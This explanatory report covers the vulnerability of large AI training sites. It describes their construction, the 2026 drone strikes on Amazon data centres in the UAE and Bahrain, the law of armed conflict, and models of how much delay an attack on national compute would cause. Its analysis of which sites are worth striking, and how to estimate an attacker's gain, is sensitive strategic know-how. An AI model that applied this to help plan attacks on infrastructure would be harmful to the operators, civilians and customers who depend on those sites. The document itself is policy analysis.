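# Protecting, dispersing and verifying the locations of large AI training sites

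## What an AI training site consists of and why its location is known

An AI training site is a data centre, or a campus of several, whose chips work together to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the model does well on a very large body of text and other data. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months. A few companies, most of them American, have gathered such chips at sites that draw as much electricity as a city. Governments now treat AI as a source of national power, so these sites could be attacked in a conflict or covered by an international agreement. Operators therefore have to ask how well they can protect their sites from attack, and negotiators have to ask how outsiders could check where the sites and their chips are.

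### From chip to campus

The smallest unit of a training site is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many multiplications at once. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes how ground sites, its point of comparison, are built from these chips. Four to eight chips sit in a server, and servers fill a rack, a tall cabinet that can draw 120 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes. Racks form a pod, the largest group in which every chip can exchange data with every other at nearly the same speed, and another network connects the pods. A site of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would hold about 8,000 such racks and cost $35–60 billion to build.

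Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's sites in unusual detail. The site has 83,000 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 MW each. Each building has four data halls, the large rooms that hold the racks, and each hall has its own three main switchboards so that an electrical fault there should not spread to other halls. If the GPUs are evenly split, each hall holds about 5% of them and each building 20%. A "back-end" network carries traffic between GPUs at 800 gigabits per second per GPU, and a slower "front-end" network connects them to everything else, including the storage that holds the training data and the ordinary servers that prepare it.

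Much of a site consists of equipment that powers, cools and connects the computers. Electricity arrives from the grid at a substation, passes through transformers and switchgear, and reaches the racks through a branching series of smaller and smaller panels. During a power cut, batteries supply electricity until the backup generators start, which usually burn diesel. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the site also needs chillers, cooling towers, pumps, heat exchangers and pipes, which *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists as central cooling plant. Some of these systems use a lot of water. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on threats to American data centres, gives a figure of up to five million gallons a day for the larger facilities. If power or cooling fails, the chips stop, even if nobody has touched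 them. Fibre-optic lines connect the campus to the outside world.

A site also needs technicians every day. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians unplug and reseat optical connectors, clean dust off fibres and replace failed links. The paper considers this constant manual maintenance a tighter limit on undersea training than power or cooling.

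### How large the largest sites are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures them by IT power, the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. It also expresses their computing capacity, or compute, as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The five largest in its newest figures are all in the United States.

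| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

These figures are estimates, and the order of the largest sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and New Carlisle in first place. Epoch estimates that its figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The sites also grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites go from empty land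 to operation in under two years. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts that Chinese site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, between 5 and 6% of the compute at Colossus 2.

The largest sites' share of national compute has to be estimated from several sources. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, and the five in the table account for about 28% of that. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the five sites hold some 13% of the world total. An abstract reprinted on the website Human Progress credits the United States with about 75% of the capacity in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers. If that share still holds, the five sites have about a sixth of American compute. This estimate is rough because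 it assumes that compute is proportional to power, and Epoch's interval alone would allow anything from a tenth to three tenths.

A strike on the five largest sites would hurt, but most American compute is elsewhere. Ownership is much more concentrated than location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Owners differ in how they distribute their compute. Epoch AI lists more than fifteen sites for Google, none of them among the five largest.

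### Why training has favoured one place

A large training run proceeds in steps. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, and each group processes a different part of the data. At the end of a step, each group has calculated its own adjustment to every parameter. The groups must combine these adjustments, so that all copies change in the same way, before the next step can begin. Models too big for one chip require more communication, because the chips that share a copy must also exchange intermediate results within each step.

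*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts ordinary data centres, which mostly carry traffic between a server and a customer, with training, where dense traffic runs between all parts of the cluster and any congestion delays the work. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to run one job, and the slowest chip sets the pace for all of them. Ardestani and colleagues found that letting individual racks manage their own power was useless at Meta's site, because a few slowed racks slow the whole job. When a piece of electrical equipment nears its limit, Meta therefore slows every chip it supplies by the same amount. Short, fast links between identical machines are easiest to build on one campus. Companies can split a run between campuses, but this makes the run slower or requires more fibre.

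Inference, which means running a finished model for users, has different requirements from training. One user's request seldom depends on another's, so an operator can put copies of the model in many places and send requests elsewhere when one copy fails. Inference needs good network links to the outside, while training needs its fastest links within the site. Inference also needs to run without interruption because users notice an outage at once, whereas training can stop for an hour without anyone outside the company knowing.

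The same campus often handles both training and inference. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models a typical gigawatt site as a training cluster and an inference cluster that share one cooling system and one grid connection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. A large site may also work on many models rather than one big one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could already complete 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An attacker who cuts the power to such a campus may therefore interrupt a commercial service and dozens of experiments, and might not affect the intended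 training run.

### What a checkpoint saves

Meta could not have finished training Llama 3, which was interrupted every three hours, if each failure had forced it to start over. Developers avoid this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model from which training can restart. A checkpoint records the parameters, the running totals that the training method keeps for each of them, and the point the run had reached in the data. After a failure, the operator replaces the broken part, loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since. With hourly checkpoints, the operator loses at most an hour of computing plus the repair time.

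A model's files are small compared with the machinery used to train it. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A full checkpoint is several times larger but still fits on a few ordinary drives, and an operator can send it to another city over a fast line in minutes or hours. An operator with a copy elsewhere can therefore lose a building, or a whole campus, without losing the model.

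Training can resume from a checkpoint after the building is destroyed only if a recent copy, the training data and the software are stored elsewhere. To continue at the same pace, the operator also needs another cluster of about the same size. It must either divert one it already owns from other work or rent one in a market where demand exceeds supply. The main losses from a successful attack are therefore time and equipment. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and their network and the rest is for land, buildings and utility works.

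### Why the address is public

A company building a site of this size has to tell a lot of people about it. Diesel generators need an air-quality permit, and the application may give the address, the owner, the number of buildings and a blueprint. The grid operator has to plan for hundreds of megawatts of new demand. Companies also announce sites to investors, customers and local governments from which they want tax relief. Anyone can buy satellite images, and most large sites are recognizable in them by the substation and the rows of cooling units and generators. Epoch AI had six separate sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene alone. But companies keep some things private, especially which company uses which part of a site, and sites under 100 MW often escape notice.

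In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare national strength in AI with air power, which depends on aircraft but also on airfields and carriers that an enemy can find and hit. Help Net Security's article on their model, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, likewise concludes that an adversary can locate, measure and degrade the AI capability in a nation's data centres.

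### Four threats, four responses

Protection that works against one kind of attacker may do nothing against another.

A thief wants a copy of the model and has no reason to damage the site, so the operator may not notice the theft. Encryption, strict limits on who can read the parameter files, and close monitoring of what leaves the network all help protect against theft. Storing spare checkpoints in other cities protects against the bombing of a site, but it also gives thieves more copies to target.

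Cyber sabotage stops or corrupts training from a distance, through the software that runs the chips or the systems that control power, water and cooling. American Security Project cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which spent ten months inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. Even an operator with excellent security can depend on a utility like that one.

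Local physical sabotage requires someone at or near the site, such as an employee, a contractor, an intruder or a protester with a homemade explosive. Fences, guards, background checks and spare parts all help, though American law does not generally require background checks for staff with access to AI data centres. In industry surveys cited by American Security Project, breaches by insiders were five times as frequent as those by outsiders, which suggests that measures against insiders should come before higher fences.

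Guards at a site can't stop a military attack by missile, drone or bomb. States ordinarily provide air defence, but the American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American sites abroad. This became a practical question on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

What follows covers both local sabotage and military attack, together called kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction by anyone. The two overlap, since a state can hire a saboteur and launching a cheap drone does not require an army.

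An operator has four physical options for protecting a site against kinetic attack. Hardening makes a fixed site harder to damage or quicker to repair. Dispersal spreads an operator's chips, or a single training run, over several sites so that no single strike stops everything. The operator can also hide a site so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim, or make it mobile so that information about its position goes out of date. Hardening and dispersal can work even if every address is public, but hiding or moving a site works only if permits, grid applications and satellite images don't reveal its current location. Not everyone wants these measures to succeed, because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, requires rivals' sites to remain within reach of sabotage.

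Verifying a site's location is a separate task, done by somebody other than the operator. A government that restricts chip exports may want to know whether the chips stayed with the buyer, and the parties to a treaty may want to know that nobody has an undeclared cluster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as a form of independent verification where public information is incomplete, but the images show buildings rather than the chips inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verifiers should instead track the chips from the factory onwards, because a developer could spread a cluster over several ordinary-looking data centres, and about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. An operator that hides a site from missiles also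 hides it from inspectors, unless it tells them the location.

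## What happened when data centres were attacked in the Gulf in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of a regional war, drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing and storage. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February and had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against neighbouring countries that host American forces. It targeted airports, hotels, and oil and gas sites as well as military bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described the AWS strikes as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres in any conflict.

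### What the drones hit

At about 4:30 pm local time, something struck an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire. AWS referred only to "objects" in its first notice, which 404 Media quoted. Firefighters shut off both the main power supply and the backup generators while they put out the fire. Late the next day, AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to damage a facility in Bahrain.

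AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, the Washington think tank CSIS judged the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* lists rented servers, file storage and databases among them, which customers use to build almost everything else. Banks, payment companies, delivery apps and business software across the region therefore had outages. In Bahrain, one group of buildings lost power, and on 3 March AWS could not say when power would return.

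The effects of the attacks stayed mostly within the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts the attacks with earlier software faults at AWS that disrupted services around the world. The drones damaged only the buildings they reached, whereas a software fault can spread to every site that runs the same program.

### Why the backup arrangement failed

AWS divides its business into 39 geographic regions, and each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, and AWS intends each to keep running when another fails. A customer who wants a reliable service runs copies of it in two or three zones. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others take over, often without users noticing.

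The zones of a region have to be fairly close together because copies of a database must exchange every change quickly. Chan gives the maximum distance as 100 kilometres. That is far enough to keep a fire or a local power cut from affecting more than one zone, but both UAE zones were within reach of the same drone attack.

This arrangement relies on the zones failing independently. If each of three zones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, and the failures were unrelated, at least two would fail on the same day about once in nine hundred years. That estimate doesn't apply when an attacker sends a drone to each of two zones, because the failures then have a common cause.

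On 1 March the UAE region lost two of its three zones. If customers had spread their work evenly, losing one zone would have raised the load on each of the others by half, which a careful operator can plan for, but losing two would have tripled the load on the last. Some databases also accept a change only when a majority of copies agree, to keep the copies consistent, so a database with one copy in each zone could not accept changes after two zones were lost. TeleGeography concluded that the double loss broke the standard recovery plans, which rely on the other zones in the same region. Customers were responsible for arranging any backup farther away.

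The same thing happened more slowly in Bahrain. The region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took it completely offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that AWS later acknowledged the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

### The state of repair

On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS could not restore any data that customers had kept only in the UAE zone that burned on 1 March, or only in the Bahrain region. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, so all three now counted as affected, up from two in March. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using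 backups or copying data while they could still reach it.

In late October the Bahrain region and parts of the UAE region were still out of service. AWS promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. Eight months is a long time for damage that CSIS called moderate, but it is a poor estimate of how long a bombed data centre takes to rebuild. This is because the fighting never fully stopped, a second attack hit Bahrain during repairs, and AWS may have seen little point in installing new servers within range of more drones.

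The facilities attacked were ordinary cloud data centres, not known training sites for frontier models. An AI developer with checkpoints in another city would have avoided the permanent loss of data, but would have had more trouble moving its work. AWS customers could move because most of them needed only a small share of another region's machines, which would not be enough to continue a large training run.

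The attack is also weak evidence of the risk to sites in Texas or Ohio. Iran lies just across the Gulf from the UAE and Bahrain, and it was already at war and firing at many other targets. Anyone attacking a site in the American interior would need long-range missiles or people inside the country, and would have to accept a war with the United States. The effect of losing power or cooling carries over best, because either loss stops a training cluster just as it stops a cloud service.

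### Later attacks and threats

On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. According to CSIS, the centre held salary data for the Iranian army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which had claimed responsibility for the attack on Amazon. Salary payments to parts of the Iranian military stopped.

At about the same time, Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. In late March, the IRGC published a list of 18 such companies, including American technology firms and G42, an Emirati AI company. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle. The video included a map of the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which had not been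 public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The site was near an air base that hosts American troops.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but were exchanging fire again within weeks. On 21 July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no independent confirmation, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* treats the strike as fact. Even if the strike happened, it would have changed little for customers, because Amazon's cloud region there had been offline since April.

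The threats continued in October, when the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) listed data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables as at risk if the United States attacked again. The speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and investors that supply AI companies with money, land or energy. Iran had already hit one company's data centres, so operators could not dismiss these threats as bluff, even though they were easy to make and may have been meant to frighten investors.

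### Iran's reason and the law of armed conflict

The IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in American military and intelligence work. There is some truth to the general claim that Amazon supports the US military. Kahn reported that the military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's AI model Claude. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that Amazon is also one of four companies on the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, which supplies cloud computing to American forces.

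It is much less clear that any of this work took place in the buildings Iran hit. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* cites researchers writing in the law journal Just Security, who noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on military bases. Moving that data to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorisation, and the researchers knew of none. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. RUSI, a London defence think tank, suggests other motives: hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defence missiles and imposing economic costs.

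The law of armed conflict applied to the attacks whatever their motive. Just Security explains that Iran's bombardment started an international armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, and that the same rules bind the aggressor and the victim. Whether a state had the right to go to war is a separate legal question.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives, and a commercial data centre is not normally one. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) sets out the two conditions under which it becomes one:

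1. The site's use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising the site offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A site that meets both conditions is a lawful target even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still respect proportionality, which forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It must also take precautions, such as doing what it can to verify the target beforehand. Taken literally, the Fars statement describes bombing a site to find out what it is used for, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify the target first.

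The second condition is harder to apply to a data centre than to an arms factory. Suppose an army runs its planning software in a commercial cloud. The software contributes to military action, so the building that hosts it meets the first condition. But if the software restarts in another country within minutes of a strike, the attacker gains little, and it is doubtful that the building meets the second condition. The banks and hospitals that use the same data centre may be slower to recover.

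Opinions on the Gulf strikes differ partly because some people apply these conditions more strictly than others. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, takes the possible military use of data centres seriously but finds that the public record does not show that the Amazon sites met the conditions. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, and that governments, operators and their customers must take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Iran's Mehr News Agency argued that a data centre loses its civilian immunity once its computing serves both the economy and the military. That argument leaves out the second condition and proportionality, and would expose nearly every large cloud company to attack.

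Other states read the rules broadly before Iran did. In the Yale Law Journal, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace attacks on mixed-use sites to the American bombing of Iraq's electricity system and bridges in 1991. They also found that American air strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018 hit a wide range of such sites and caused great harm to civilians. The United States has therefore helped to weaken the protection that American companies' data centres now need.

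*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises two further questions that remain open. One is whether military data could itself be a lawful target, which might justify damaging the building that stores it. The other is when technicians might lose their protection as civilians by taking a direct part in hostilities. Both questions matter for a company that trains AI models for a defence ministry. Its site might count as a military objective because of what the model is for, even before anyone has used it.

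### Who pays for the damage

A company whose data centre is destroyed in a war may be unable to get compensation from the attacking state. Tech Policy Press cites a century-old case in which a telegraph company, Cuba Submarine, sought compensation from the United States for property destroyed in war. The company's contract required it to carry official messages for Spain, which was at war with the United States. The tribunal ruled that a state owes no compensation for legitimate acts of war. Today's cloud companies are in a similar position because they carry government and military work alongside that of other customers. The precedent does not apply to unlawful attacks, but collecting damages from Iran would still be difficult.

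Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so an operator needs separate cover. The only published evidence on the price of this cover is EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), which mentions a sharp increase in insurance costs in the Gulf but gives no figure. Analysts whom EnterpriseAM interviewed in October said that, despite the increase, work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had continued without any general stoppage.

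### What changed for building abroad

The clearest change is to the UAE's planned AI campus, which was originally designed as a single 5 GW site covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. That is more than twice the power Microsoft plans for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the government was revising the design. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead, and officials were also considering underground sites and air defences. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review, so dispersal is likely but not settled.

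Operators have stayed in the Gulf but become more secretive. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), a senior Oracle executive said the company had added sites in both countries since the spring and would add more, but he was reluctant to say where they all were. He also described growing interest in "digital embassies", which let a country move its data and services abroad while keeping control of them. These would directly address the problem in March, when many customers' only backups were in the same region. Some customers, such as banks, would still need regulators' approval.

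New commitments are harder to interpret. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about the region. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the 5 GW campus, yet more than a year after the announcement it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress in the UAE. Companies have a reason to sound confident while they wait to see whether the war resumes, so leases and completed buildings will be better evidence than their statements.

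The US government made it easier to send chips to the UAE while the threat of Iranian attack continued. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes a rule published in July that lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced American AI chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, received similar freedom for their own projects in the country. The government evidently judged that the commercial and diplomatic gains were worth the risk of losing some chips in an attack.

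*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, argues that the US government should make that judgement separately for each kind of work. Inference works better close to its users, whereas training depends much less on location. Brookings also points out that an agreement with the host government can cover ownership, access and export controls but cannot guarantee the chips' physical safety.

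## Estimating what a site is worth to an attacker and to its operator

How much an operator should spend on protecting a site depends on how much it would lose if the site were destroyed and how much an attacker would want to destroy it. The operator would lose chips, buildings, revenue and time. The attacker would gain mainly from the delay, since it can't collect the lost revenue or use the ruined chips, and any losses from retaliation would reduce that gain. These two values can differ widely, so the operator needs to estimate both.

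### What the operator loses

A first estimate of the operator's loss has two parts:

Loss = replacement cost + (months out of service × monthly value of the compute × share of the work that cannot move elsewhere)

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, models the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. In its model, a new American site of that size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity and current prices. Epoch AI's cost model, scaled down to 100 MW, gives a construction cost of about $3.8 billion.

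If an attack destroys the whole site and none of its work can move elsewhere, the operator loses the $3.8 billion site and the revenue it would have earned during rebuilding. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project typically takes 24 months from approval to running chips. If rebuilding takes as long, the lost revenue is up to $4.8 billion, and it exceeds the cost of the site after about 19 months. The operator saves some electricity, but less than 5% of revenue in their model. The total loss is around $8 billion, or somewhat less because the land survives and ageing chips would have earned less in the second year.

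Downtime can therefore cost an operator more than damaged equipment. An attack that cuts the power for six months costs such an operator about $1.2 billion in revenue, even if every chip is intact and the damaged parts are cheap.

The same paper puts the cost of opening a site a year late at only $550 million, about 5.5% of the site's value over 12 years. That figure applies better to an attack on a half-built site than to one on a running site. A late opening postpones revenue, and the operator may not yet have paid for the chips. When a running site loses power, the operator already owns the chips, which lose value while idle.

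The owner and the user of a site may be different companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, a joint venture of developers and investors owns the buildings, Oracle leases them and supplies the chips, and OpenAI uses the computing power. A strike would hurt all three, and their contracts and insurance would determine who paid. An AI company that uses a site only for training earns no direct revenue from it, but can value the lost time at the price of renting the same compute elsewhere.

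### What raises or lowers the loss

Whether an early or a late attack delays a training run more depends on whether a recent checkpoint survives. Suppose the developer has an up-to-date checkpoint in another city and a spare cluster half the size. If the attack comes on day 9 of a 90-day run, the remaining 81 days of work take 162 days and the run finishes 81 days late. An attack on day 81 leaves 9 days of work, which take 18 days, so the run finishes 9 days late. Without a surviving checkpoint, the late attack is worse because the developer must repeat 81 days of work instead of 9.

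A developer that loses compute in an attack can move some of what remains from inference to training. Suppose it splits its compute evenly between inference and research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and loses 30% of the total. It can keep research at full strength by cutting inference from 50% of the original total to 20%. An attacker trying to delay research would gain very little, although the developer's customers would lose more than half of their service. This works only if the surviving chips have network links fast enough for training, which many inference sites lack.

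Replacement time depends on the part that takes longest to arrive. A company with chips already on order can send them to another site, so it waits less than one that has to place a new order. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a supplier's delivery date for the specific unit is a better guide than an average. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list equipment shortages, permits and grid connections among the obstacles that delay new sites. A damaged site may still have its permits and grid connection, so rebuilding could take less than 24 months. OpenAI brought the first 147 MW at Abilene into operation in 13 months.

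Better algorithms further reduce the operator's loss. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes how better chips and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given performance. A developer that loses half its chips may be able to train the planned model on the rest a year or two later. But the same savings let more competitors train such a model, so the developer may still lose its lead.

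Any estimate also goes out of date quickly. In December 2025, when Fairwater Atlanta was the largest site, Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to have about ten times Atlanta's training capacity by the end of 2027.

### How soon a country's compute recovers

For the attacker, the estimate looks like this:

Expected gain = (chance of success × months of delay × value of a month's delay) − expected cost of retaliation − cost of the attack

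The value of a month's delay is a political judgement, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the delay itself.

Suppose a country has an amount of compute C, which grows by a factor g each year. Without an attack it would have C × g^t after t years. An attack destroys a fraction f. If the country goes on buying all the chips it had planned to buy, it remains short by the same amount, f × C, and after t years it has

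C × g^t − f × C

This equals the old level, C, when g^t = 1 + f. Taking logarithms gives the recovery time in years:

t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

For f = 0.9 and g = 2.5, the result is 0.642 / 0.916, or 0.70 years. A country that lost nine tenths of its compute would be back at its old level in about eight months.

Recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate, and estimates of that rate differ. *AI Compute Growth Simulator*, an interactive page based on Epoch AI's data, gives 3.3 for the world. The table shows the recovery time in months at growth rates of 3.3, 2.5 and a much slower 1.5.

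| Share of compute destroyed | g = 1.5 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Half | 12.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Nine tenths | 19.0 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| All | 20.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 |

The first row is roughly the share of American compute at the five largest sites. The last row is the time in which compute would have doubled anyway, because doubling it takes as many new chips as the country has now.

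A country that has regained its old level of compute can still be behind schedule. After eight months, the country in the example has only 53% of the compute it would have had without the attack. Its compute is about six months behind schedule a year after the attack and about two months behind after two years.

When a country loses compute, its research slows by a smaller proportion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of agreements to pause AI development, assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. On that assumption, if a country lost 90% of its compute, its research would fall to 32% of the planned pace at first and recover to 80% a year later. It would lose about six months of research over two years. Destroying the five largest American sites would set the United States back about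 one month. The developers that used those sites would lose more, since a site with a small share of national compute can hold a large share of one company's.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that chips keep arriving. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers make the lithography machines and memory they depend on. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a war stopped production, a country that had lost 90% of its compute would stay near 10% of its original level until the factories reopened or it found chips elsewhere. The shortage would also hurt other buyers of the same chips, possibly including the attacker.

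A partial shortage also lengthens recovery. If purchases fall to a fraction p of the plan, recovery takes ln(1 + f/p) / ln(g) years. With f = 0.9 and g = 2.5, that is about 8 months if purchases go as planned, 13 if they are halved, 20 if they fall to a quarter and 30 if they fall to a tenth.

Purchases could fall that far if investors lost confidence, even with every chip factory intact. The industry already needs a great deal of outside money, and the Hoover Institution (2026) says one limit on the AI race is the capacity of capital markets to supply up to $9 trillion over five years. War also makes each site more expensive to insure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. For a prolonged war, they assume a much lower annual premium of 1% of capital spending, which would still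 add $380 million a year for a gigawatt site costing $38 billion.

New chips also need buildings and power. The formula assumes that the sites already planned will provide them, so recovery is slower if the attack also damages those sites or the grid that was to supply them. It also assumes a single attack, which an operator shouldn't rely on, because Amazon suffered a second strike in Bahrain during repairs.

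### A 2026 model of strikes on national compute

A more detailed quantitative model, published in 2026, estimates how long attacks on American or Chinese compute would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. It starts with a forecast of world compute and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate each country's share and how that share is spread over sites. It then uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how compute speeds up software improvements. For each attack, it removes some of a country's compute and calculates how much later the country reaches a given level of AI.

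The scenarios fall into three classes:

| Class | What the attack destroys | Effect on the country's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of existing compute or the chip supply chain | Losing existing compute causes little delay. Losing the supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early |
| Medium | Existing compute and the supply chain together | The peak delay is not much longer, but later attacks still cause substantial delay |
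| Maximal | The same, followed by 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delay, because losses continue as the country rebuilds |

The result for existing compute agrees with the recovery formula. Each year adds more compute than the last, so new purchases soon outweigh even a 90% loss. An attack on the chip supply chain loses its effect when superintelligence is close, because by then the country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

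No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any of the scenarios. The rough estimate for attacks in general is a delay of one to five years, and even a limited delay would probably require hitting several dozen sites. A Chinese attack would be harder than a US one, because the United States has more sites and China itself depends on imported chips from the same supply chain.

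The defender can also make better use of the compute that survives. In one variation, the government gives 90% of it to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack, and after some minimal attacks the developer makes faster progress than it would have in peacetime.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the leading developer has a quarter of national compute and uses 37% of that to serve customers, the model's assumption for inference, leaving about 16% of national compute for research. If an attack destroys half the country's compute and the developer receives 90% of the rest, its research compute rises to 45% of the old national total. The attack would have to destroy more than about 82% of national compute to leave the developer with less research compute than before.

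### How well the model's assumptions hold up

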